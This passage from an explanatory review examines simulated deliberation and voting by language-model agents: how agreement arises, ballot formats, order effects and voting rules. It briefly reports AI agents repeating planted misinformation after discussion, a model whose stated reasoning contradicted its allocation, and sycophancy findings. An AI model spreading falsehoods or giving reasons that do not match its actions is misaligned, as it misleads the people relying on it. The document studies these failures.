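On child welfare, weighting reduced concentration further, because several evaluators in the majority had reasoned poorly from their values. On housing, concentration rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. The housing evaluators for performance (0.95) and risk-taking (0.86) had the highest coherence and mostly favoured deregulation. Those for pragmatism (0.63) and simplicity (0.61) tended to prefer public housing or rent control, and weighting made their votes count for less.

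Rewarding preference fidelity can reduce the variety of views that count. In 19 of the 35 housing debates, the weighted and unweighted counts produced different winners. Pragmatism lost influence because the model that played it reasoned badly, which is not evidence of how many residents are pragmatists or how good their reasons are. Sela sensibly recommends publishing both counts.

The scores seem fairly stable. GPT-5.2 scored a sample of the same reasoning, and its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.74 on child welfare and 0.88 on housing. Both models may still favour an evaluator whose policy suits the vocabulary of its value. A security evaluator can easily use words like "stability" when it supports a proven programme, but connecting security with deregulation is harder.

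### How much agreement to expect

Deliberation can reasonably produce some convergence, so the agreement in the AI Council need not all be artificial. On child welfare, intensive support for families won all 25 debates with one model and 32 of 35 with seven models. That option also offered families the most help, so evaluators with quite different values could have had good reasons to choose it.

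Sela tried to separate sound agreement from suspect agreement by examining pairs of values that should conflict, such as security and risk-taking. In the child welfare debates, the evaluators disagreed in 34% of these pairs, with both reasoning from their own values. They agreed in another 21% with both reasoning from their own values, and in a further 21% with at least one not doing so, so about half of the agreement was suspect by this test. The figures are rough because half of the pairs involved creativity, which a programming quirk had left without its own evaluator.

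Real deliberation gives a rough sense of how much convergence is normal. In the assemblies that Flechtner used for comparison, diversity fell by about 6%, from 18.8 to 17.6, so most of the original disagreement remained. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two online deliberative polls covering 32 countries and found that participants' opinions converged on some issues and spread out on others. Only the control groups, whose members just answered the survey twice, converged consistently.

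A narrower spread of opinion is therefore poor evidence of either learning or collapse. Goyal and colleagues also look at whether people change places. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 before a discussion. If they end at 4, 5 and 6, everyone has stayed in the same order and the extremes have moved inwards, which suggests conformity. If they end at 5, 4 and 6, the spread is the same but the first person has overtaken the second, so at least one of them has probably reconsidered. Kendall's τ captures the difference:

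τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

τ is 1 in the first case and (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33, in the second. τ was lower among people who had deliberated than in the control group on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other.

People would also change places if they answered at random. The control groups account for this in the human data, and a simulation would need an equivalent, such as agents that answer the survey again without discussion.

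In a third poll, with 617 participants in 116 groups, Goyal and colleagues compared what people said with how opinions changed. The more support speakers expressed for a proposal, the more their group's opinion shifted towards it, and this correlation was stronger when speakers justified their views well. Raising new points showed no comparable correlation. These results don't establish cause, but they suggest that the justification scale measures something that matters in human discussion. Jang and colleagues' simulations showed little sign of the same connection.

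### Telling learning from collapse

Researchers can tell learning and collapse apart by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the agreement survives:

| What researchers can do | If the agents learned | If the discussion collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same agents as sealed monologues | Their views change much less | Their views change about as much |
| Remove the argument that seemed to persuade an agent | The agent keeps its old view | The agent switches anyway |
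| Run the same personas on another model | The outcome is broadly the same | The outcome changes with the model |
| Compare considerations with policy rankings | Changes in one explain changes in the other | Agents agree on policy but not on the reasons |
| List the facts still in use at the end | Facts that support minority views remain | Mostly general statements remain |

No single row is enough. An agent that changes its mind in a monologue may have thought of a good argument by itself, and two models that share a bias can produce the same wrong outcome. Comparing considerations with rankings also fails if all the agents were alike from the start.

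Researchers need to check the facts even when agents clearly influence one another. In an experiment in *The Deliberative Illusion*, one agent in each group received a piece of misinformation about a news story, while the others received true facts. GPT-4.1 had recognised every falsehood when it could read the full article. But after a discussion among GPT-4.1 agents, 59% of the groups' final conclusions contained the misinformation, and 37% of the honest agents repeated it in their own conclusions. Only 13% of the groups that adopted a falsehood early on had dropped it by the end. Researchers using only the first two tests in the table could easily have mistaken this for learning, because the agents had responded to what they heard.

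## How opinions become ballots

At the end of a discussion, the delivery driver's agent might say that closing the street at weekends is fine as long as vans can unload before ten. Voting rules can't count a remark like that, so researchers have to ask the agent for a ballot. The ballot's format determines how much of the agent's view is counted and how much of the ballot the model has to make up.

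### Five ballots from one opinion

Suppose the driver likes weekend closure best, could live with an open street and opposes permanent closure:

| Format | What the voter has to do | The driver's ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | Name one option | weekends |
| Approval | Name every acceptable option | weekends, open |
| Ranked | Put the options in order | weekends, open, closed |
| Score | Rate each option from 1 to 5 | weekends 5, open 4, closed 1 |
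| Cumulative | Share out 10 points | weekends 6, open 4, closed 0 |

A single-choice ballot requires only a favourite. An approval ballot also requires a threshold for what is acceptable, and a ranking requires an order among options the agent may never have mentioned. Scores and points require a strength of preference, which the driver's remark doesn't convey. None of the five ballots can record the condition about unloading unless "weekends, with deliveries before ten" is listed as a separate option.

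Each format also has variants. Researchers may let voters approve any number of options or require exactly five. They may ask voters to rank every option or only their top five, which leaves the other options tied for last place.

### What the prompt has to specify

A voting prompt needs to list the options, give each one a label that the agent can copy, and state the ballot rules and the answer format. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) gave agents the same instructions that human voters had received, such as "Select exactly 5 projects." Agents wrote a # before each project's number so that a simple program could find their choices.

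*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) simulated a referendum on public transport in Chicago, with one agent for each of the city's 77 community areas. Before voting, each agent had to consider how a policy would affect residents' disposable income, their non-essential spending and their ability to get around. Researchers who give such instructions can compare the agents' reasoning more easily, but they are also telling the agents what to care about. The agents opposed taxes more strongly than the study's transport model would recommend, possibly in part because two of the three considerations were about household money.

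The prompt must also specify whether the agent is voting or predicting someone else's vote. Yang and colleagues told each agent that it was a student and asked what it would personally like to fund. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) instead asked which projects a person with a given profile would prefer.

Some researchers ask agents for probabilities. In *FlockVote*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each simulated American estimate its chances of voting for Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, or neither. Researchers then have to decide how to turn these probabilities into votes. If 100 agents each report a 55% chance of voting for one candidate and a 45% chance of voting for the other, adding up the probabilities gives the first candidate 55 votes, but counting each agent's likelier choice gives that candidate all 100.

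### Ballots that break the rules

Models sometimes rank an option twice, leave one out or refuse to vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* sets out rules for a program that reads the ballots. A valid ranking contains every option exactly once and nothing else. The agent may separate the options with commas, arrows or line breaks. The program ignores any explanation if the response clearly marks one final ballot, and rejects a response with two contradictory ballots. An agent may approve of nothing, but must state this explicitly so that the program doesn't count a missing answer as a protest.

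Researchers can then discard the invalid ballot, ask the agent again or repair the ballot. The same benchmark scores an invalid ballot as if the agent had voted sincerely, and reports the number of invalid ballots separately. This scoring is reasonable in a test where the researchers wrote the agent's true preferences, but in a simulated election it would hide the agent's failure to cast a valid ballot.

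Discarding invalid ballots can change whose votes are counted. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found few invalid answers from models trained to follow instructions, but some of these were refusals to make a decision, such as whether to hire someone. If agents with extreme personas refused more often than others, discarding their ballots would make the simulated public look more moderate.

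Repairing invalid ballots also involves guesswork. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, agents running on LLaMA-2 often spent more than their 10 points, so the researchers scaled the ballots to give every voter equal weight. If an agent gave three projects 5 points each, scaling would reduce each to 3⅓. That is fair if the equal split reflects the agent's preferences, but the split may instead be the result of an arithmetic error.

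### 180 students and 180 agents

Yang and colleagues compared agents with 180 university students who had taken part in an online experiment on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. The students had 60,000 Swiss francs to allocate among 24 projects in Zurich, one for each combination of four districts, three categories (nature, culture and transport) and two costs (5,000 and 10,000 francs). The researchers collected votes from 180 agents in each set-up, using GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B, both long superseded.

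They compared overall rankings of the projects with Kendall's τ (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse) and individual ballots with Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = projects on both ballots ÷ projects on at least one of them

Two ballots of five projects with two in common score 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. Ballots filled in at random would average about 0.13.

| | Students | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA-2 |
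|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between ballot formats (average τ) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the students' overall ranking (τ), no persona | – | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| The same, with personas | – | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Similarity to individual students' ballots (Jaccard), no persona | – | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| The same, with personas | – | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The top row compares the overall rankings that each group produced under four formats: unlimited approval, exactly five approvals, a ranked top five and 10 points. A τ of 0.81 means that about 90% of project pairs were in the same order under two formats. For LLaMA-2, about 72% were.

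Individual agents could be far less consistent than these totals. One GPT-4 agent without a persona approved four cycling projects and later divided its 10 points among the same four. Its ranked ballot contained none of them and began with car-free Sunday festivals and a cooking workshop for children. The agent's prompt described it only as a university student in Zurich, so little besides the model's own tendencies could keep its ballots consistent.

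The students also varied much more than the agents in how many projects they approved, from 2 to all 24. GPT-4's agents approved a median of 5, and LLaMA-2's mostly approved around 7. An approval ballot can show how easily a voter is satisfied, and the agents hardly differed in this.

#### Reversing the list

Listing the projects in reverse order changed LLaMA-2's overall ranking so much that τ between the old and new results was −0.2. GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed. But when the researchers kept the order and reversed only the project numbers, which carried no information about the projects, some of GPT-4's lowest-ranked projects rose to the top.

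A project's place on the list did not significantly predict its place in the result, so a researcher who checked only whether the agents favored early options would have found nothing wrong. Reading the agents' explanations would not have revealed the problem either, because each agent gave convincing reasons for its vote.

#### Too faithful to the description

Without personas, GPT-4's agents strongly favoured transport. They gave free bike-repair workshops more than five times the share of votes that the students had. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model relied on a stereotype of what university students want.

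Personas reduced this bias. The researchers wrote each persona from a student's survey answers about their district, their favourite categories, and how much district, category and cost mattered to them. As the table shows, agents with personas voted more like the students they represented. Having agents think about their interests before seeing the list brought no further improvement.

But GPT-4's agents then followed their descriptions too closely. The students gave only about half of their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category, while the agents gave such projects a larger share. Yang and colleagues think people also vote for what would benefit others. For example, a student from the north of Zurich who likes trams may still vote for trees in the east.

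The way the researchers wrote the personas may have made this worse. Each student had divided 100 points among the three categories. A score above 50 became "a strong preference", a score from 33 to 50 became a plain preference, and the persona left out anything lower. One student gave transport 60 points, nature 30 and culture 10, but the persona mentioned only transport, so the agent could not have known that the student preferred nature to culture.

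An agent like this would do well on any test of preference fidelity, because its ballot follows from its persona. It still misrepresents the student, and the researchers could detect this only because they had the student's real ballot.

#### Varied or accurate

The randomness in a model's answers depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks an unlikely next word:

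ratio of two probabilities at temperature t = (their ratio at temperature 1)^(1/t)

If a model is four times as likely to name a bike lane as to name a garden at temperature 1, it is 16 times as likely at temperature 0.5 and twice as likely at temperature 2.

GPT-4's overall ranking was closest to the students' at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the agreement between the two rankings (τ) only from 0.39 to 0.37, while the average difference between agents' ballots (1 minus their Jaccard similarity) rose from 0.44 to 0.67. Even higher temperatures could make the ballots as varied as the students', but also more random and less accurate. Yang and colleagues consider 1.5 a reasonable balance.

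Temperature is a poor substitute for real differences between people. Two students vote differently because they want different things, and each would probably vote much the same way tomorrow. At a high temperature, an agent with the same persona may vote differently from one run to the next.

### Individual votes in Aarau and the United States

Majumdar and colleagues compared agents with real voters on a larger scale. They used survey records from about 17,000 people for three US presidential elections, and data from a 2023 participatory budgeting campaign in the Swiss town of Aarau. In Aarau, 3,314 people had answered a preliminary survey about five hypothetical projects. In the actual vote on 33 projects, 505 voters had given enough information about themselves to build agents.

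The researchers score an agent by listing the pairs of options in which the person put one above the other and checking which of these pairs also appear in the agent's ballot. Agreement averaged 84.5% in the US elections, 28.0% in the Aarau survey and 5.68% in the actual Aarau vote.

These percentages are not directly comparable. A two-candidate US ballot has only one pair, so a coin toss would score 50%, and the personas could include the person's party and ideology. In Aarau, a voter who supports three of the 33 projects ranks each of them above the other 30, which makes 90 pairs. If the score is the share of those pairs that the agent reproduces, picking three projects at random would average about 8.5%. In the survey, picking two of the five projects at random would average 30%. By this rough calculation, the agents predicted individual ballots in Aarau no better than random picks would.

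The personas may not have contained enough information to predict the ballots. A neural network trained on the same personal details did only slightly better, so a better language model might not have helped much. Yang and colleagues' agents had an easier task, because their personas described interests in the same categories that the ballot used to label projects. In Aarau, the simulated winners matched the real winners much better than the simulated ballots matched the real ballots, especially under proportional rules.

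Majumdar and colleagues also measured how well the same voter's ballots agreed across formats. People averaged 97.1%, while the four models with reported averages scored between 71% and 76%. Part of this gap comes from how the human ballots were collected. In the actual vote, people filled in only a points ballot, and the researchers derived their single choices and approvals from it, so those ballots could hardly contradict each other. In the survey, people answered in all three formats, but one after another and about only five projects, so they could easily remember their earlier answers.

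Llama3-8B was the most consistent model across formats, which Majumdar and colleagues attribute to its tendency to choose from a small set of projects. It also agreed with people's individual choices less often than any other model they tested, so an agent can be consistent across formats by repeating the same wrong choices.

### Order and format effects since 2025

Zhou and colleagues, who used models from 2024, found that some agents changed their vote when the two candidates swapped places in the answer template. One agent, an elderly woman in Pennsylvania, gave Trump 0.3 and Harris 0.5 when Trump came first, and Harris 0.3 and Trump 0.5 when Harris came first. The model wrote the same numbers in the same order regardless of the names. Changes to the background text also moved Democratic support in the state from 36.2% to 58.6%. Zhou and colleagues call these changes minor rephrasing,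 but they also say the versions differed in how much content they included, so the wording may not explain the whole shift.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) studied models that answer as members of demographic groups. Reversing the order of the answers on a rating scale shifted the models' responses by an average of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly one step on a five-point scale. The models favoured answers near the end of the list, and this bias seemed to come from the underlying model rather than the personas.

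Order effects are smaller in many recent models but have not disappeared. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to pressure from users, found that listing an answer first made models only 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose it. GPT-5-mini was an exception, favoring the first option by 15.8 points when it could restate its view freely but the last option by 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. A correction that reduces order bias in one ballot format could therefore increase it in another.

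The way a question is asked can affect the answers of even the strongest models. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what someone wanted in a flight, flat or hotel room. The researchers asked how much the person would pay for each item, and separately how much the price of one would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If the person would pay $300 for one room and $340 for another, and both have the same price, raising the price of the better room by $40 should make the two equally attractive.

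The two methods gave significantly different answers in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13%, they clearly favoured opposite items. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, 6 out of 48, while GPT-5.5 had 1. The study compared prices, not votes, but the same problem arises when options are scored one at a time or compared in pairs. People are also inconsistent about prices, but Ford and colleagues did not test them, so the results don't show whether the models are less consistent than people.

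An approval ballot can consist of a separate yes-or-no question for each option. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models, including those that reason step by step, can still be extremely biased towards "yes" or "no". Researchers can often correct for this bias by measuring how the model answers a question with no content.

Forcing a choice can also create preferences. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of cases where they stated preferences directly. The test covered the models' own preferences, not those of personas, but a ballot without an option to abstain could hide the same indifference in a simulated voter.

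These newer tests show that the sensitivity to order and format that Yang and colleagues found persists, though it now varies a great deal between models. None of the tests repeats the Zurich vote, so they can't show how today's models would handle its 24 projects and four formats. The trouble with arithmetic may have been specific to weaker models, since GPT-4 Turbo already spent exactly 10 points every time.

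### Checking the ballots

Researchers have to test agents' ballots directly, because the reasons an agent gives may not match its ballot. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), in which models themselves divided a budget among projects, includes a case where the final allocation contradicted the model's reasoning.

Researchers can start by shuffling the options. The three high-street options can appear in only six orders, so every agent can vote once in each. With 24 projects there are too many orders to try them all, so each agent should get a random one. The project numbers and the answer template need shuffling too, since changing either one alone has changed votes. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reverses the scale for half of the answers, which balances out the bias in the average but doesn't correct individual ballots. If an agent's vote depends on the order, it may be more honest to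 count that agent as undecided.

Repeating an identical prompt can't replace shuffling the order of the options. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on pairs of statements from political science studies. JEV chose the same statement 98.6% of the time when the researchers repeated a request exactly, but reversing the order of the two statements changed nearly 9% of its choices.

Repeating a vote can still reveal an unstable result. Yan and colleagues ran their Chicago referendum ten times with the temperature at zero, which should remove nearly all randomness. The same policy won every time with GPT-4o, but with Claude 3.5 one policy won six times and another won four. The two policies differed in their sales tax, which was 0.5% in one and 1% in the other. Repeated ballots also show whether the variety in an electorate's votes comes from its personas. If one agent's ballots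 differ from each other as much as from other agents' ballots, the variety comes from the temperature setting instead.

Researchers can collect ballots in more than one format, using separate prompts so that agents can't copy their earlier answers. If an agent is consistent, its single choice will be at the top of its ranking, and it will rank every option it approves above every option it doesn't. Yan and colleagues compared a ranked top five, exactly five approvals and unlimited approval. With GPT-4o, the same policy won in all three formats, but unlimited approval spread the votes more widely and included seven policies that no agent had chosen in the other two. The format would therefore matter to a researcher who wanted to know which policies the public would tolerate, rather than only which one would win.

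## Single-winner rules: how the same preferences produce different winners

Two voting rules can elect different options from the same ballots, even if every ballot is valid and matches its agent's preferences. Suppose 21 agents rank three plans for the high street. Plan A leaves it open to cars, plan B closes it at weekends, and plan C closes it permanently.

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
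|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | B | C |
| 7 | C | B | A |
| 6 | B | C | A |

### Three winners from one set of ballots

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes plurality as the most widely used rule. Plurality counts only first choices, so A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for C and 6 for B.

Instant runoff, or ranked-choice voting, works in rounds. If no option has more than half of the first choices, the rule eliminates the option with the fewest and moves each of its ballots to the next option listed. Here B is eliminated first, and all six of its ballots move to C, which then beats A 13 to 8.

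The Borda count, with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third places, gives these totals:

A: 8 × 2 = 16
B: 8 × 1 + 7 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 27
C: 7 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 20

B wins, although it came last under plurality and went out first in the runoff.

B is also the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8 and C by 14 to 7 in one-to-one contests. Plurality elects A even though A is the Condorcet loser, losing to both B and C by 13 to 8. Jean-Charles de Borda, after whom the Borda count is named, pointed out this weakness of plurality in the 18th century.

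A Condorcet method is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. These methods differ in what they do when the majority preferences form a cycle. Copeland's rule gives an option one point for each contest it wins and half a point for each tie. Minimax elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Ranked pairs accepts the majority results one at a time, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any that would complete a cycle. All three rules elect B in this example.

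The economist Eric Maskin argues that Condorcet voting is better than plurality, runoff voting and ranked-choice voting, partly because it respects the will of the majority. Others prefer the Borda count, which can pick a different winner. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one candidate beats each of three rivals, the closest by 11 votes to 10. That rival does as well as the first candidate against the third and much better against the fourth, so it wins the Borda count. Condorcet and Borda disagreed about whether the size of a victory should matter, and theorists still have not settled the question.

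In the high-street example, a researcher who chose the rule after seeing the ballots could present any of the three plans as the agents' decision without miscounting any votes. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the rule in advance, and can publish the full rankings so that others can recount them.

### Which errors change the winner

Suppose one of the seven C-first agents drifts during the discussion, without being persuaded, and votes B, C, A. The first choices are now 8 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. Instant runoff eliminates C instead of B, the six remaining C-first ballots move to B, and B beats A by 13 to 8. The runoff winner has changed from permanent closure to weekend closure because one agent swapped its top two options. A still wins under plurality, B still wins the Borda count (with 28 points to 19 and 16), and B is still the Condorcet winner.

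Other errors affect other rules:

| Error in the ballots | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | C | B | B |
| One C, B, A agent votes B, C, A | A | B | B | B |
| One A, B, C agent votes C, B, A | C | C | B | B |
| Three A, B, C agents vote C, A, B | C | B | C | B |
| Four A, B, C agents vote A, C, B | A | C | C | C |

A single wrong ballot can change the winner under plurality or instant runoff. Under the Borda count, or any Condorcet method, it takes at least three. But Borda and Condorcet methods are more sensitive to errors in lower choices, as the last row shows. The four agents there still put A first and have only swapped their second and third choices. The swap has no effect under plurality, which ignores lower choices, or in the runoff, which never counts the lower choices of A's supporters. Under the Borda and Condorcet methods,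 B had won largely because A's supporters ranked it second, so the swap makes C the winner.

The agents' lower choices are also the most likely to be guesses, because personas often don't specify them. A researcher who trusts only the agents' first choices therefore has a reason to be wary of the Borda count, even though it withstands stray errors well in this example.

The voting rule therefore determines which simulation errors matter and how much. Researchers can calculate the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner, and report it with the result. That number is reassuring only if errors are independent of each other. Three agents are 14% of this electorate, and in Jang and colleagues' open discussions a far larger share changed sides, usually in the direction of the model's bias. No voting rule can protect the result from an error that large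 if most of the changes are in the same direction.

### Arrow's theorem and the criteria each rule fails

Since each of these rules has a flaw, one might hope to find a better one. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to what any such search can achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a procedure that turns a finite number of voters' rankings into a ranking for the group:

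- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible preference profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y.

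Arrow's theorem states that if there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count all violate independence, because small changes to the example can alter how two options compare in the result even though no agent changes its ranking of those two. If the six B-first agents moved B to the bottom, C would overtake A under plurality. If two A-first agents moved B above A, B would replace C as the instant-runoff winner. If the seven C-first agents moved A up to second place, B's seven-point Borda lead over C would disappear. Majority contests between pairs of options satisfy independence, but they can produce a cycle, which violates social ordering.

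Voting theorists also use criteria that are not part of Arrow's theorem. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, compare common rules on five criteria, including independence:

| Rule | Majority | Condorcet | Monotonicity | Consistency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | meets | fails | meets | meets | fails |
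| Instant runoff | meets | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Borda count | fails | fails | meets | meets | fails |
| Ranked pairs | meets | meets | meets | fails | fails |

The majority criterion requires a rule to elect any option that more than half of the voters rank first. The Borda count can violate it. If 11 agents ranked the options A, B, C and 10 ranked them B, C, A, then B would win by 31 points to 22, despite A's majority. The Borda count would also miss the Condorcet winner here, since A would beat each of the others head-to-head by 11 to 10.

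Monotonicity means that an option can't lose because voters move it up their ballots. Instant runoff violates this in the fourth row of the table of errors, where three agents move C from last place to first. C then has 10 first choices, B has 6 and A has 5. Instant runoff eliminates A instead of B, A's five ballots move to B, and C loses by 11 to 10. C would have won without the extra support. In a simulation, a discussion that persuaded agents to support permanent closure could therefore make that option lose.

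Consistency requires that if two groups of voters each elect the same option, the rule also elects it when it counts their ballots together. Instant runoff can violate this, which matters to researchers who run many small discussion rooms, because every room could choose the same plan and the combined ballots could still elect another.

A failure in the table means that a rule violates the criterion for some set of ballots, but not necessarily that this happens often. Researchers can sometimes rule out the ballots that cause problems. The 21 agents' preferences are single-peaked when the options are ordered A, B, C, so their majorities can't form a cycle. If all possible profiles were single-peaked in this way, a researcher could drop the requirement of unrestricted domain and decide by majority contests. List and colleagues found that real discussion moves people towards single-peaked preferences.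 Researchers can easily check agents' rankings to see whether discussion has the same effect on them.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes scores or grades as one way around it. But adding up scores makes sense only if one agent's 4 means the same as another's, and Arrow doubted that anyone could compare the strength of different people's preferences. An agent's score may also reflect the model's tendencies in choosing numbers more than the persona's preferences.

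### Testing voting rules on exam questions

Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems in which language-model agents work together, mostly on practical tasks and games. They found that most let one agent decide or used plurality, and that none used any other ranked voting rule. So they built GEDI, a software module that counts agents' rankings under several rules.

In the test, ten agents running on the same model ranked the answers to multiple-choice exam questions without seeing one another's rankings. GEDI combined the ten ballots, and the group was right if the correct answer came first. The test covered eight models, all now old, and three sets of questions. The ranked rules were plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count, minimax, ranked pairs and Bucklin voting, which adds second choices to the first choices, then third choices, and so on until an option has a majority.

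Voting often improved accuracy, but the choice among these rules made little difference. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, GPT-4 was right 75.6% of the time when one agent's ballot decided the answer, 82.5% under plurality, and 81.9% under each of the other five ranked rules. For every model, the best and worst ranked rules were less than a percentage point apart on MMLU. The largest gap on any test was 2.3 points, between plurality and the Borda count, for a small Llama model on questions with ten possible answers.

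The similarity probably arises because, on most exam questions, at least six of the ten copies of one model put the same answer first. Every ranked rule in the test except the Borda count must then choose that answer. Among the 21 agents, no option is the first choice of even half, so the rules can produce different winners.

Accuracy on exam questions is also weak evidence of how well a rule represents preferences. The correct answers don't depend on the ballots, so a rule can score well by ignoring a mistaken minority. In the high street example, the minority isn't mistaken, and how a rule treats its wishes is much of what researchers want to know. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest building a benchmark that measures representation.

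Two of their other findings are more useful for simulated deliberation. The first is that plurality placed the correct answer among the group's top few choices less often than the Borda count and ranked pairs did, because those rules were better at ranking wrong answers at the bottom. Plurality collects no information about what voters like least, which is also why it can elect a plan that 13 of 21 agents put last.

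The second finding is that letting a model decide after it has seen everyone's ballots was, in most cases, less accurate than counting the votes. A simulation does something similar when it asks a model to announce "the view of the group". The deciding model evidently relied on the ballots even when they were worthless. When the researchers secretly replaced them with random ones, GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU fell to 36.9%, below the 60.8% that a single agent's ballot achieved.

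Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the ten voters with agents that voted at random. Most rules kept their accuracy until about four voters were random. A simulated public may be less robust if its agents share a bias, because they would push the result the same way, whereas random votes tend to cancel out.

### Chicago's simulated referendum

Yan and colleagues compared voting methods on a question with no reference answer. In their simulated Chicago referendum of October 2025, the 77 community agents voted independently on 27 policies. Each policy combined one of three bus fares, one of three sales-tax rates and one of three charges for car trips.

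With GPT-4o, the same policy won in all three ballot formats. It combined a fare of $0.75, a sales tax of 1% and a charge of $0.50 per car trip. Yan and colleagues counted the rankings by instant runoff and the other ballots by adding up approvals. They conclude that the result was not very sensitive to the voting method.

Three methods may elect the same option because most voters in a divided electorate like it fairly well, in which case the agreement reflects the option's broad appeal. They may also agree because the voters are so alike that any sensible rule would produce the same winner.

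The second explanation fits Chicago better. The published averages for the agents' first choices are so close to the winning policy that, by a rough calculation, more than 85% of the agents must have ranked it first. With a majority that large, the policy wins the runoff on the first count and is also likely to get the most approval votes.

The spread of votes points the same way. Yan and colleagues measure it by entropy:

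entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of all votes that went to a policy, and the sum runs over the 27 policies. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of policies that would produce the same entropy if they shared the votes equally. Each agent ranked five policies, so the minimum is 5, which occurs when all 77 agents list the same five. GPT-4o's agents scored 6.7.

The researchers then replaced the community agents with agents that each played an "average" resident of Chicago. These agents chose the same policy in eight of ten rounds, and a version with a higher charge for drivers in the other two. Community agents given data on local incomes and travel habits produced the same eight-to-two split. Representing 77 different communities apparently had little effect on the winner.

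Community agents for areas with more low-income households preferred lower sales taxes, as one would expect, but the difference was tiny. With other characteristics held equal, the preferred tax was at most about 0.03 percentage points lower in the area with the most such households than in the area with the fewest, while the rates on offer were half a point apart.

Claude 3.5's ballots would have been a better test of the voting methods. Its votes were spread as widely as if agents had divided them equally among 16 policies, and the runoff winner varied from one round to the next. However, the researchers compared the three methods only on GPT-4o's ballots, so it is unknown whether the methods would have agreed on Claude's. The researchers also did not compare either model's votes with the preferences of real Chicagoans, so the greater variety in Claude's votes does not by itself show that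 its electorate was more realistic.

### When a false ballot gets a better result

So far, every agent has either voted sincerely or misreported its preferences by mistake. A strategic voter deliberately misreports its preferences to get a result it likes better.

In the original example, C wins the runoff, and the eight agents who prefer A rank C last. Suppose two of them vote B, A, C instead. The first choices become 8 for B, 7 for C and 6 for A, so A is eliminated. Its six ballots move to B, which beats C by 14 to 7. By falsely ranking B first, the two agents get their second choice instead of their last. If only one of them did this, each option would have 7 first choices. B would then win if the tie-breaking rule eliminated A or C, and C would win if it eliminated B.

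Agents can also gain by voting insincerely under plurality. A wins, although the six B-first agents rank it last, and if two of them voted for C instead of B, C would win by 9 to 8. Under the Borda count, no agents can gain this way in this example, but some can when 11 agents rank the plans A, B, C and 10 rank them B, A, C. Sincere ballots then elect A by 32 points to 31, but if two of the B-first agents rank A last, B wins by 31 to 30.

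The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that this problem is general. It applies to any rule that elects a single winner without using chance and under which at least three options can win. Unless one voter always dictates the result, there is some preference profile at which a voter can gain by submitting a false ballot. The theorem doesn't establish how common such profiles are or whether voters will recognise them.

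The theorem's conclusion may not hold for rules that fall outside its conditions. *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (2014) describes the best-known exception, the median rule for single-peaked preferences. In the high street example, each agent would name only its favourite, and the researchers would sort the agents by favourite in the order A, B, C. The middle agent, the 11th of 21, favours B, so B wins. An A-first agent that named B or C instead could only move the middle towards C, so it has no reason to lie. The rule works only if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line.

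The other solution is to use a randomised rule. If researchers draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, no voter can gain by lying. But B, the Condorcet winner, would then have only a 6 in 21 chance of winning, the lowest of the three options. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) explains Gibbard's later result that a randomised rule must amount to picking a voter by lot and electing their first choice if it never rewards lying and never elects an option when everyone prefers another.

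Strategic ballots are a particular problem in simulations because researchers cannot tell from a ballot alone why an agent cast it. An A-first agent that votes B, A, C may have been persuaded by the discussion, drifted towards the model's default answer, or voted strategically to keep C from winning. A test of preference fidelity that compares the ballot with the assigned ranking counts all three as departures, even though the strategic agent is acting on its assigned preferences.

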